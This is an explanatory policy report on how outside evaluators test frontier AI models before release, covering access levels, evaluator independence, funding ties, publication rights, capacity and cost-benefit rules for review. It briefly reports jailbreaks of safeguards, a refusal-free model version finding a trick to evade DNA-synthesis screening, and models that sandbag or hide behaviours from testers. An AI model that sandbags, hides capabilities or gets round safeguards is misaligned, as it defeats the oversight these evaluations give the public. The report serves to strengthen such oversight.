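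## What third-party evaluators need in order to add anything

Outside evaluators need enough access to find what a developer missed and enough independence to report it. Some evaluators have only one of these. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would embed evaluators in the company, with access much like an employee's. But NPR reported that Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. SecureBio specialises in biology and has its own rules against conflicts of interest, but it had only four business days with GPT-6 Astra.

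### Four kinds of evaluator

**Government institutes**, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI in the United States, can draw on classified information and have no product to sell. They suit tests that need such information or large teams of attackers. Their weakness is that they depend on developers in both countries to grant access voluntarily.

Nonprofits usually specialise, as SecureBio and METR do. They are a good choice for designing new tests and for questioning a developer's interpretation of its results. SecureBio keeps some of its tasks entirely private and compares models' scores on them with their scores on its other tasks. If a model does much better on the tasks that other people have seen, it may have been trained on them.

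Paid contractors can supply engineers and equipment for well-defined technical work, such as building a simulated network or attacking a model's filters for several weeks. The developer chooses the contractor and can hire a different one next time.

**Embedded evaluators** are best placed to inspect the conditions of testing and to check whether a company follows its own policy, which a visitor with only a copy of the model can't do. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that most third-party evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard to judge whether a company's internal safeguards are adequate. On-site evaluation is common in nuclear power. But people who work alongside a company's staff for a year may become reluctant to embarrass them, and working on site doesn't give a generalist the expertise to judge a virology test.

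Secrecy law limits who can test a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons. The US Atomic Energy Act makes information about weapon design secret by default, and people need government clearance to see it. A nonprofit without cleared staff could ask a model how to design a bomb, but it couldn't check the answer against real designs. Writing a good answer key might itself create secret information. The developer's own staff usually lack clearance too, so a serious test needs government specialists. The public would then learn little beyond the overall result. A second opinion would have to come from another cleared group, such as a different national laboratory.

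### What access consists of

"External testing" can range from a few days of typing questions to weeks of work on the model's internals. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts.

Evaluators first need access to the model. With "black-box" access, they can only send requests and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. They may still get several versions of the model, including one that doesn't refuse requests. "Grey-box" access lets them train the model further on their own data and see some of its internal workings, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next piece of text. With "white-box" access, they can examine and change the model's internal states and set their own objective for further training.

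Evaluators also need information about the training data, the tools and settings of the released product, the developer's own test results and the safeguards. At a minimum, a developer can say whether its own results contradict the evaluator's, as OpenAI once did when it told METR that they did not. METR could have learned far more from the full transcripts of OpenAI's tests, which would show whether a low score came from the model's inability or a badly run test. But transcripts can contain details about specific pathogens or ways around the safeguards.

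Third, evaluators need time. In one to three weeks, they can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests or rerun tests that failed for technical reasons. A longer evaluation takes more of the developer's staff time, may delay the launch, and leaves more time for the model to change before release.

More access, time or information can only partly make up for a lack of the others. Log-probabilities let evaluators get a precise result from fewer runs, which helps when time is short. But extra documents are of little use to evaluators who have no time to read them, and black-box testers will struggle to find a hidden behaviour planted in a model even with a complete description of its training data.

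### The three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine the parts into three access levels. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | What evaluators get | False negatives it can catch | Risks it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, including versions without refusals or filters; basic facts about training and internal results; details of the safeguards; at least 20 business days | Refusals that look like inability; abilities that the developer's own prompts failed to bring out | Someone misuses the unprotected model or leaks a way around the safeguards |
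| AL2 | Further training on the evaluators' own data; log-probabilities; control over how the model picks its words; the developer's test methods; at least 20 business days | Abilities that appear only after further training; dangerous answers too rare to show up in a small sample | Evaluators could work out parts of the model's design; the training data they use could help an attacker |
| AL3 | White-box access; full internal test reports and transcripts; detailed training data; more than 20 business days | Hidden behaviours and possible sandbagging; errors in the developer's own tests | Someone could reconstruct parts of the model or learn exactly what its filters miss |

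AL2 helps evaluators detect rare answers. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who samples 100 answers has about a 10% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). With the log-probabilities available at AL2, the evaluator can read the answer's probability directly. Log-probabilities are less useful for a long laboratory protocol, because a correct one can be worded in countless ways.

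The evidence for AL3 comes from models whose internals are already public. White-box methods have uncovered harmful behaviour and possible sandbagging in those models, but Charnock and colleagues know of no outside evaluators who have tried these methods on a closed commercial model. It is reasonable to expect similar benefits for closed models, though nobody has shown how large they would be.

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the evaluation. They think AL2 is "clearly within reach" today. Developers can reduce the security risks by letting evaluators work through an interface or on company premises, which keeps the model on the developer's servers. They can also limit each person's access and record what everyone does. These measures take staff time, and a company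 without experienced people may find them hard to set up before a launch.

The three levels are also an attempt to interpret the EU's Code of Practice, which asks for "appropriate" access. On this reading, AL1 is the minimum a signatory must provide. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation. They also acknowledge that they could study only public access terms, so their levels may understate what some companies already allow in private. RUSI, a British security think tank, consulted 39 experts and set out the risks of each type of access in a matrix (RUSI, 2026), so a developer that considers AL2 too dangerous should be able to name the risk.

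### An example: SecureBio and GPT-5.6 Sol

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's model before its limited release on 26 June. OpenAI switched off its biological content filters for the tests. SecureBio had access to several versions of the model, including the one OpenAI expected to launch and a "railfree" version of it that had not learned to refuse. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio chose the methods.

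AL1 provides this kind of model access, and it prevented a false negative. One task asked the model to design genetic sequences that would evade the screening used by DNA suppliers. The version meant for launch refused to try. The railfree version set a record. In most attempts, it found a known trick that fooled a commercial screening program, though the trick would be inconvenient in practice. If SecureBio had tested only the launch version, it would have learned that the model refused but not that it was capable.

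In a protein-design test, Sol did better than any earlier model on every task it attempted, but it refused the highest-level planning steps, so its score may understate its ability.

SecureBio's published summary mentions none of the methods that AL2 adds, such as further training on SecureBio's own data. That training might have revealed abilities that prompting alone didn't reveal in the railfree version.

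Time seems to be the weaker part of these arrangements. SecureBio (2026) had access to Sol's predecessor, GPT-5.5, from 2 to 9 April, or six weekdays, while AL1 calls for at least 20. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic gave outside evaluators about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In such cases, evaluators get the model access AL1 specifies but not enough time to use it fully.

SecureBio tested Sol's safeguards only after the limited release. Sol refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. It answered 99% of the safe prompts, so it wasn't blocking much legitimate work. A finding like this is most useful before anyone outside the company has the model, but the limited release gave OpenAI a chance to improve the safeguards before a wider release.

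### Who pays

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the people who ran them and their funders. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators appear repeatedly, and some receive funding from the developers they help to evaluate. The rest of their money comes from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The mapping depends on what evaluators and funders disclose, so it could miss other ties.

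Evaluators differ in what payment they accept from AI companies. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes nothing from others. It discloses which companies pay, and never accepts payment that depends on the results. NPR reported that METR gets some of the computing power it uses on AI companies' products for free, but says it takes no other payment from the companies or their employees. METR also shares a building with some AI company staff, and some people on its projects have close personal relationships with people at those companies.

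METR refuses fees, but it relies on early access to new models, which it could lose. Disclosing this dependence lets readers take it into account but doesn't remove it.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the minimum conditions for embedding evaluators. It argues that many belong to one network with shared funders and overlapping staff. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Much of the network's money comes from donors associated with effective altruism, a movement long concerned about AI risk.

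This criticism has some merit, because agreement between evaluators who share funders and assumptions is weaker evidence than it looks. But a donor worried about AI risk has little reason to want a dangerous model declared safe, so this bias would mostly be the opposite of a developer's. Former employment ties are also hard to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. A sensible rule would keep people from evaluating a company they recently left but still let them evaluate others.

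Accenture's conflict is more direct, because an unfavourable report could damage a business relationship unrelated to evaluation. If that business is significant, the arrangement doesn't meet the Forum's conditions. The two companies didn't address this in their press releases. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also questions whether Anthropic's approach will lead to meaningful oversight.

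### Who sets the scope and who can publish

AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, covers access, conflicts of interest and control over the analysis. SecureBio helped to write it and has added rules of its own. OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors in September 2026, and they overlap a good deal with SecureBio's rules. OpenAI wants assessors to be able to "challenge our assumptions", according to Constantin, and SecureBio insists on choosing its methods and writing its own conclusions.

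The differences matter most when the findings are bad. OpenAI wants time to fix problems before publication and the right to request redactions. SecureBio shows developers its reports in advance so they can identify confidential business information, but does not let them remove unfavourable results. SecureBio also chooses to withhold hazardous details, and states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

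A developer's right to request redactions is compatible with SecureBio's rules, as long as the evaluator can refuse them. But a developer may have more power than that, as OpenAI did over some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol.

SecureBio's rules set no deadline for the developer's comments. The EU Code normally limits delays to 30 business days, but only for research that outsiders do after release. A contract for pre-release testing should therefore set a date after which the evaluator can publish its conclusion, even if some technical details have to wait for a fix.

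OpenAI's principles also start from the areas that OpenAI wants outsiders to assess. OpenAI offers "grey box access" for attacks on the safeguards, but this needn't include the further training and log-probabilities that Charnock and colleagues include in their definition of grey-box access. An evaluator with complete freedom within the agreed areas could still miss a danger outside them.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) similarly warns that badly designed assessment could overlook the most important ways that AI causes harm and do more to protect companies than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A similar problem could arise if an assessor confirmed that OpenAI's evidence supports a safety case about cyberattacks,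 and OpenAI then cited the assessment as proof that the model was safe in general. SecureBio's rules don't solve this, because they protect an evaluator's freedom once it has a project but don't determine which projects a developer will agree to.

Evaluators need to be able to talk to staff in order to notice what lies outside the agreed scope. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three employees, two of whom believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive company information. In September, Senator Blumenthal (2026) had written to OpenAI about reports that it restricted independent auditing of its agents' escapes. Whoever is right about the dismissals, other employees may now be more careful about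 what they tell an evaluator. An access agreement could make them less wary by listing what staff may discuss and protecting those who discuss it.

*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* objects to the whole arrangement, arguing that evaluations move the burden of proof away from AI companies. If evaluators look for danger and find none, the company can go ahead without ever having shown that its model is safe. This fairly describes what happens when a developer treats a four-day test as clearance. The objection is less convincing when the developer has to make the case for safety and the outsider looks for faults in it, because a short or inconclusive test then leaves the developer's case unproven.

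### Whether companies act on the findings

An evaluator's finding can be correct, independent and public and still have no effect. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) is the broadest attempt so far to measure what companies do about such findings. It covers 1,120 separate findings from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

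The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse, meaning they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of those, 179 met the criteria for a significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and explicitly linked to the finding. A change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access would count.

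They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Of the 211 adverse findings, 40 had some documented effect on government policy, but only one case involved binding action.

These figures don't show that companies ignored 86% of serious findings. If an evaluator privately told Alder, the invented company in earlier examples, about a weakness, the study would miss any fix that Alder made quietly before launch or announced without crediting the evaluator. The study also leaves out findings that never appeared in a public report, which may include many from tests before release, when changing a model is easiest. The researchers had to judge which risks were significant and which responses were proportionate, and others might judge some of them differently.

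The study could also err in the other direction, because it relies on companies' own accounts and a documented fix may not work. Still, the results show that outsiders usually can't tell whether a company has acted on a serious finding. That could change if developers had to reply publicly to each finding, even if only to disagree. The Belfer Center recommends formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the fixes, modelled on the oversight of industries such as food, drugs and transport.

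GPT-5.5 shows why outside evaluators need to check the fixes. Before the model's release in April 2026, AISI found a "universal jailbreak", a method that reliably gets around a model's safeguards, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified serious cyber jailbreak. But *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (Transformer, 2026) reports that AISI couldn't properly test that version. AISI's work was still useful, since it apparently led to stronger safeguards, but OpenAI released the model with only its own word that they were strong enough.

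METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, described earlier, is the clearest case of an outside evaluator contradicting a developer's internal conclusion. But METR disputed an argument and did not find a dangerous ability that Anthropic's tests had missed.

There are few public cases like these. Neither shows an outside evaluator stopping or delaying a release because of a dangerous capability, and there seems to be no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 that does. Developers may have privately changed their plans after an outside warning, but that possibility is a poor basis for judging how much protection outside review provides.

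### Whether there are enough evaluators

Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Not all of them could evaluate whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and they tend to be small. SecureBio's AI team tripled in size during 2025 (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026, *SecureBio AI*), but it has also taken on more work, as part of a group that will spend three years developing and running tests for the European Commission on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

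Dave Kasten of the research group Palisade told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, and that he expects this to get worse. A small team can't keep several virologists available in case a developer asks for an evaluation.

A rough calculation shows how many evaluation teams a universal duty would require. Suppose that 12 developers each release four models a year, and that every model needs a separate outside evaluation for each of the four risks in the EU Code. That makes 192 evaluations a year. If each takes one team 20 business days, a team that works 220 days a year could do 11, so about 18 teams would be enough. If preparing tests and writing reports adds another 20 days to each evaluation, the number rises to about 35.

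That is a manageable number for an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year. But about nine of the 35 teams would have to specialise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where qualified people are scarcest and some need clearance. Developers also don't space their releases evenly. If six of them released models in the same month, they would need six of these specialist teams at once, and some of those teams would have little to do the month after.

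A universal requirement for outside evaluation could improve the terms that evaluators get. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies can now almost dictate terms, and he wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. If developers couldn't release a model without an evaluation, they would have a strong reason to give evaluators enough time and access. The EU's exemption for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator weakens that incentive.

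But if outside review becomes mandatory before there are enough qualified evaluators, the result could be many cheap, shallow reviews. Demand is already growing. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. New firms would enter the market, and a developer free to choose among them might prefer the one that asks the fewest questions.

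The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body that would accredit evaluators and fund their work. If developers paid into a common fund and the clearinghouse assigned the evaluators, an evaluator would no longer risk losing its next contract over a critical report. Steady funding would also let evaluators hire specialists before a launch date is known. But the clearinghouse would need protection from its funders, and it couldn't quickly increase the supply of experienced virologists. For the next few years, a regulator that wants full 20-day evaluations will probably have to choose which models and risks get them first.

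## Where to draw the line between internal and outside review

A regulator with too few evaluators can choose from roughly four rules. It could require outside review of every frontier model, or only of models near a capability threshold. It could also leave the review to developers and either audit some of them at random or make them all publish their results.

### Review of every frontier model

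Anthropic (2026) wrote in its June proposal for governments, the *Advanced AI Framework*, that "self-assessment is not enough." The proposed rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Each developer would have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator "regularly", starting within six months of enactment. The evaluator would have access to the developer's unredacted risk report and most capable models, and would publish its own view of the risks.

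Anthropic's framework doesn't tie these reviews to releases, so a new model could come out between two of them. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei, the company's chief executive, compares AI models to aircraft and argues that they should pass a technical inspection before release. Under his proposal, a government agency could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

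OpenAI had published its blueprint eight days before Anthropic's. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reproduces and annotates the text, which would require CAISI, the federal testing center, to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan points out that this makes the rule weakest when CAISI is busiest, and suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead.

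SecureBio has a narrower proposal. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* calls for independent biological evaluations of any model that the US government buys or deploys. This trigger is easy to apply because nobody has to guess what the model can do, though it would miss a model that no agency wanted. (SecureBio sells no models but does evaluate them, so it could gain work from such a rule.)

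SecureBio would also give developers some protection from lawsuits if they submit to testing and fix the problems it finds. Anthropic, by contrast, says in its framework that complying with a federal regime should not shield a company from liability. Protection would encourage developers to look for dangers early. But if the evaluator misses one, the people harmed might have nobody to sue, so any protection should at least depend on how thorough the evaluation was.

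The main problem with reviewing everything is capacity, since by the earlier estimate doing so could take about 35 teams. Khan counts about five frontier developers and thinks the government could assess them itself, perhaps faster than it could build a private industry of assessors. That would ease the problem, although Khan accepts that the workload could grow as companies release more versions.

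### Review near a threshold

The Frontier Model Forum considers outside assessment most valuable for models that are approaching or have reached a capability threshold. For a model far below the threshold, it thinks a targeted check of the developer's own work may be enough. The Forum leaves the decision to developers. Its priorities make sense because, if the threshold is 60%, the conclusion that a model is below it is much easier to overturn when the model scores 58% than when it scores 20%.

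If outside review is required only when a model scores close to the danger threshold, the developer learns whether review is required from the same test the outsider is supposed to check. Suppose a hypothetical developer, Alder, has a model that would score 70% on a virology test if the testers brought out its full ability. The threshold is 60%, and any score above 50% requires outside review. If Alder's elicitation is slightly poor and the model scores 57%, an outsider reviews the test and may find the mistake. If the elicitation is so poor that the model scores 40%, no outsider reviews the test, so the rule misses the larger error.

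A regulator can avoid this by using a trigger that doesn't depend on the test. Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024), in *AI and biosecurity*, propose one for biological models, meaning models that work with data such as genetic sequences and protein structures. They would require an independent evaluation before release for two kinds of model:

- models trained with very large amounts of computing power, for example more than 10^26 operations, on very large quantities of biological data;
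- models trained with less computing power on especially sensitive data that is not widely available, such as new data linking viruses' genes to their capacity for pandemic spread.

A federal agency could then restrict access to a dangerous model, regardless of who funded it, but would favor openness by default. Other biological models would not need this evaluation, because Bloomfield and colleagues think controlling a vast range of AI research would probably do more harm than good.

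The exact numbers are still a matter of judgement. A few months later, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) recommended a computing threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the earlier example, even though several of the same researchers work there. It also added the developer's own claims as a useful trigger. A company that advertises its model's skill at designing viruses has little basis for arguing that the skill is too weak to test. The center would save evaluators' time by using reviews on paper to pick out the models that need testing.

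Training data is a poor trigger for outside review when a general-purpose model learns biology from ordinary text. Bloomfield and colleagues recognise part of this problem and suggest that models able to run laboratory experiments on their own might need evaluation whatever their training data. For general-purpose models, a regulator could instead consider computing power or how well similar models from other companies have scored in outside tests.

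Some researchers would wait before regulating at all. One of them, Ouagrham-Gormley, argued in Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024) that "we absolutely need to better understand the capability itself" first. This is a good argument against restricting models on little evidence, but a weaker one against requiring evaluations, since they are one way to get better evidence.

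### How much a second reviewer helps

The probabilities and costs in the rest of this section are invented. Suppose Alder's own team and an outside reviewer each miss a real danger 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time.

In practice their errors will probably be correlated, because a danger that is hard for one team to detect is often hard for the other. If each misses a danger with probability m, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

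P(both miss) = m² + ρ × m(1 − m).

A correlation of 0 means the two reviewers' errors are independent, and a correlation of 1 means they always miss the same dangers. If each reviewer misses 20% of dangers (m = 0.2) and their errors have a correlation of 0.5 (ρ = 0.5), the formula gives a combined miss rate of 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12. Adding the outside reviewer therefore cuts the miss rate from 20% to 12%, half the reduction that a reviewer with independent errors would bring.

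Reusing the developer's tests raises the correlation between the two teams' errors because any flaw in the tests affects both. If Alder's questions leave out the kind of help that makes the model dangerous, an outsider who asks the same questions will get the same false reassurance. Rerunning a test is still useful for finding software faults and scoring mistakes, but new methods are better at finding gaps in what the test covers.

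A correlation of 0.5 could arise if the shared test misses the danger in about 11% of cases, whichever team runs it, and each team independently misses the danger in 10% of the rest. Adding a third team with the same test would then lower the miss rate only from 12% to 11.2%, and more teams could never bring it below about 11%. A second team that misses 40% of dangers, but independently of Alder, would bring the miss rate down to 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. A less skilled reviewer with new tests can therefore reduce the miss rate more than an expert who reruns the old ones.

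### When review is worth its cost

Outside review pays when

p × Δm × H > C,

where p is the chance that the danger is present, Δm is the fall in the miss rate, H is the harm that detecting the danger would prevent, and C is the cost of the review. The cost should include delay and the risk of leaks as well as the evaluator's fee.

If p is 10% and the miss rate falls from 20% to 12%, the left side is 0.1 × 0.08 × H, or 0.008H, so the harm must exceed 125 times the cost. A $2 million review would be worth its cost if it could prevent more than $250 million of harm, or more than $125 million if the reviewer were fully independent.

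H is smaller than the damage a disaster would cause, because nobody may ever misuse the model and the developer may ignore the reviewer's finding. A catastrophic risk can therefore fall below that threshold, even though the damage in California's definition starts at $1 billion. If detecting the danger has only a one-in-ten chance of preventing a $1 billion disaster, H is $100 million and the $2 million review doesn't pay.

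The formula also supports putting the worst harms first, as Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) recommend in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*. They consider it infeasible to test a model for every biological accident or misdeed it might contribute to, so they would begin with abilities that could help cause a pandemic in people or a similar disaster among animals or plants. They group these abilities into seven categories, which come from older rules on risky research and closely match the seven outcomes in the July 2026 policy on dangerous gain-of-function research. They prefer such categories to a list of pathogens.

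If the harm at stake is $10 million, a $2 million review that cuts the miss rate by eight percentage points is never worth its cost, because the reduction would be worth only $800,000 even if the danger were certain to be present. If the harm is $100 billion, the same review is worth its cost whenever the chance of the danger is above 1 in 4,000.

Nobody knows p precisely. If Alder puts it at 1% instead of 10%, the harm has to exceed 1,250 times the cost, and a review that looked worthwhile may no longer be. The developer benefits from a low estimate, so a regulator that uses this rule should set p itself.

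### Internal review with random audits

Random audits of developers' safety claims seem to have no prominent advocate in AI policy. Anthropic's framework comes closest, suggesting that government agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers. This would stop companies from picking a lenient evaluator, but it wouldn't randomly select which models to audit. In biology, the federal review body for risky research can audit up to a quarter of researchers' negative attestations.

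An AI regulator could do something similar by letting developers claim an exemption from outside review and checking a quarter of the claims at random. If a developer made five false claims, the regulator would have about a 76% chance (1 − 0.75⁵) of catching at least one. If auditors failed to recognise one in five of the false claims they checked, the regulator would have only a 20% chance of catching each false claim, and its chance of catching at least one of the five would fall to about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). A developer that made only one false claim would have at least a 75% chance of avoiding detection.

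On average the regulator would check only one or two of the five claims, so after finding a false one, it should go back over the developer's other claims.

The penalty for falsely claiming an exemption has to be large enough to make up for the low chance of being caught. Suppose Alder saves $2 million by making a false claim and has a one-in-four chance of being fined $1 million, the maximum for a violation of California's current law. Its expected fine is $250,000, far less than it saves. The fine would have to exceed $8 million for the false claim to lose money on average. Losing the right to claim exemptions might deter false claims just as well.

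Audits do much less to reduce honest mistakes. If outsiders review a random quarter of models and lower the miss rate for those from 20% to 12%, the average across all models falls only to 18%.

An audit may also come too late. The developers of Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, also left risky viruses out of its training data, then published the model's weights, the numbers that define how it works. Bloomfield and colleagues report that within weeks other scientists had trained it further on viruses that infect humans. Those viruses were from a harmless family, but if they had been dangerous, nobody could have recalled the published copies of the model after an audit. For a model that stays on the company's servers, a late audit can still lead to new restrictions.

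A regulator could solve the timing problem by holding the draw before release. The developer would file its claim and wait a few days. If the regulator selected the model, the developer would hold the release until the review was done.

### Internal review with published results

California's current law comes close to this rule, as does New York's from January. Publication is quick to introduce because developers already produce safety reports, and Khan considers it the part of OpenAI's blueprint that is most ready to use. Anthropic supported both laws, but The Decoder reports that Amodei, citing Claude Mythos Preview's effect on cybersecurity, now thinks they don't go far enough.

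Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still relies heavily on publication. Staff write a risk report every three to six months, other staff criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether it is adequate. The company says it will work towards regular outside review, but it commits to outside review only if a report both covers a "highly capable" model and is significantly redacted.

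Anthropic itself judges whether a model is highly capable. For now, the criterion is whether the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The problem with thresholds recurs here, because if Anthropic's internal testing underestimates the model, no outside review is required. Even when a review is required, the reviewer has 30 days to comment on a report that management may already have approved.

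Anthropic asks governments for a stricter rule than the one it has adopted. One possible reason is that a law would make its rivals pay for reviews too.

Anyone can check a complete report for bad arguments and weak statistics, which is presumably the case for requiring outside review only of redacted reports. But a reader without access to the model can't find a danger that the developer's tests missed. Publication therefore leaves the miss rate close to 20%, except where the prospect of criticism makes the developer more careful.

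Developers also decide what to leave out of their reports. Khan objects that under OpenAI's blueprint, a company would write its own safety framework, report on it and choose the redactions, while the yearly auditor would check only whether the company had followed the framework. Khan proposes that companies file a confidential, unredacted copy with a regulator, and that someone have the power to settle disputes over redactions. This would take little effort, and the regulator could at least see whether the redactions hid an awkward result.

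### The rules compared over an invented decade

Suppose developers release 48 models a year. A trigger that doesn't depend on their own tests, such as computing power or training data, selects 12 of them. Each of these 12 has a 10% chance of having a dangerous capability, and each of the other 36 has a 1% chance. As before, internal tests miss 20% of dangerous capabilities, and adding an outside review lowers this to 12%.

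| Rule | Outside reviews a year | Dangerous models missed in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Published results only | 0 | 3.1 |
| Random audit of a quarter of models, before release | 12 | 2.8 |
| Review of the 12 models the trigger picks out | 12 | 2.2 |
| The same 12, plus a random quarter of the rest | 21 | 2.1 |
| Review of every model | 48 | 1.9 |

Reviewing the 12 riskier models brings about three quarters of the benefit of reviewing all 48, compared with a quarter for 12 models chosen at random. The table leaves out the effect of random audits on developers who might otherwise lie. While evaluators are scarce, a trigger that sends riskier models to outside review seems the best place to start.

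That depends on the trigger picking out the right models. If it used the developers' own scores, the 36 models that nobody reviewed would include the dangerous ones that the developers' tests had missed most badly. Random checks on those 36 would directly prevent few misses, but they are a sensible precaution because they would show the regulator how often a supposedly low-risk model is dangerous. The regulator could then correct both the trigger and its estimate of p.

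The quality of the reviews matters more than their number. If outside reviewers used their own methods and their errors were fully independent of the developers', reviewing only the 12 riskier models would leave 1.2 dangerous models undetected over the decade. Reviewing all 48 models every year would leave 1.9 undetected if the reviewers reused the developers' tests and so made correlated errors.
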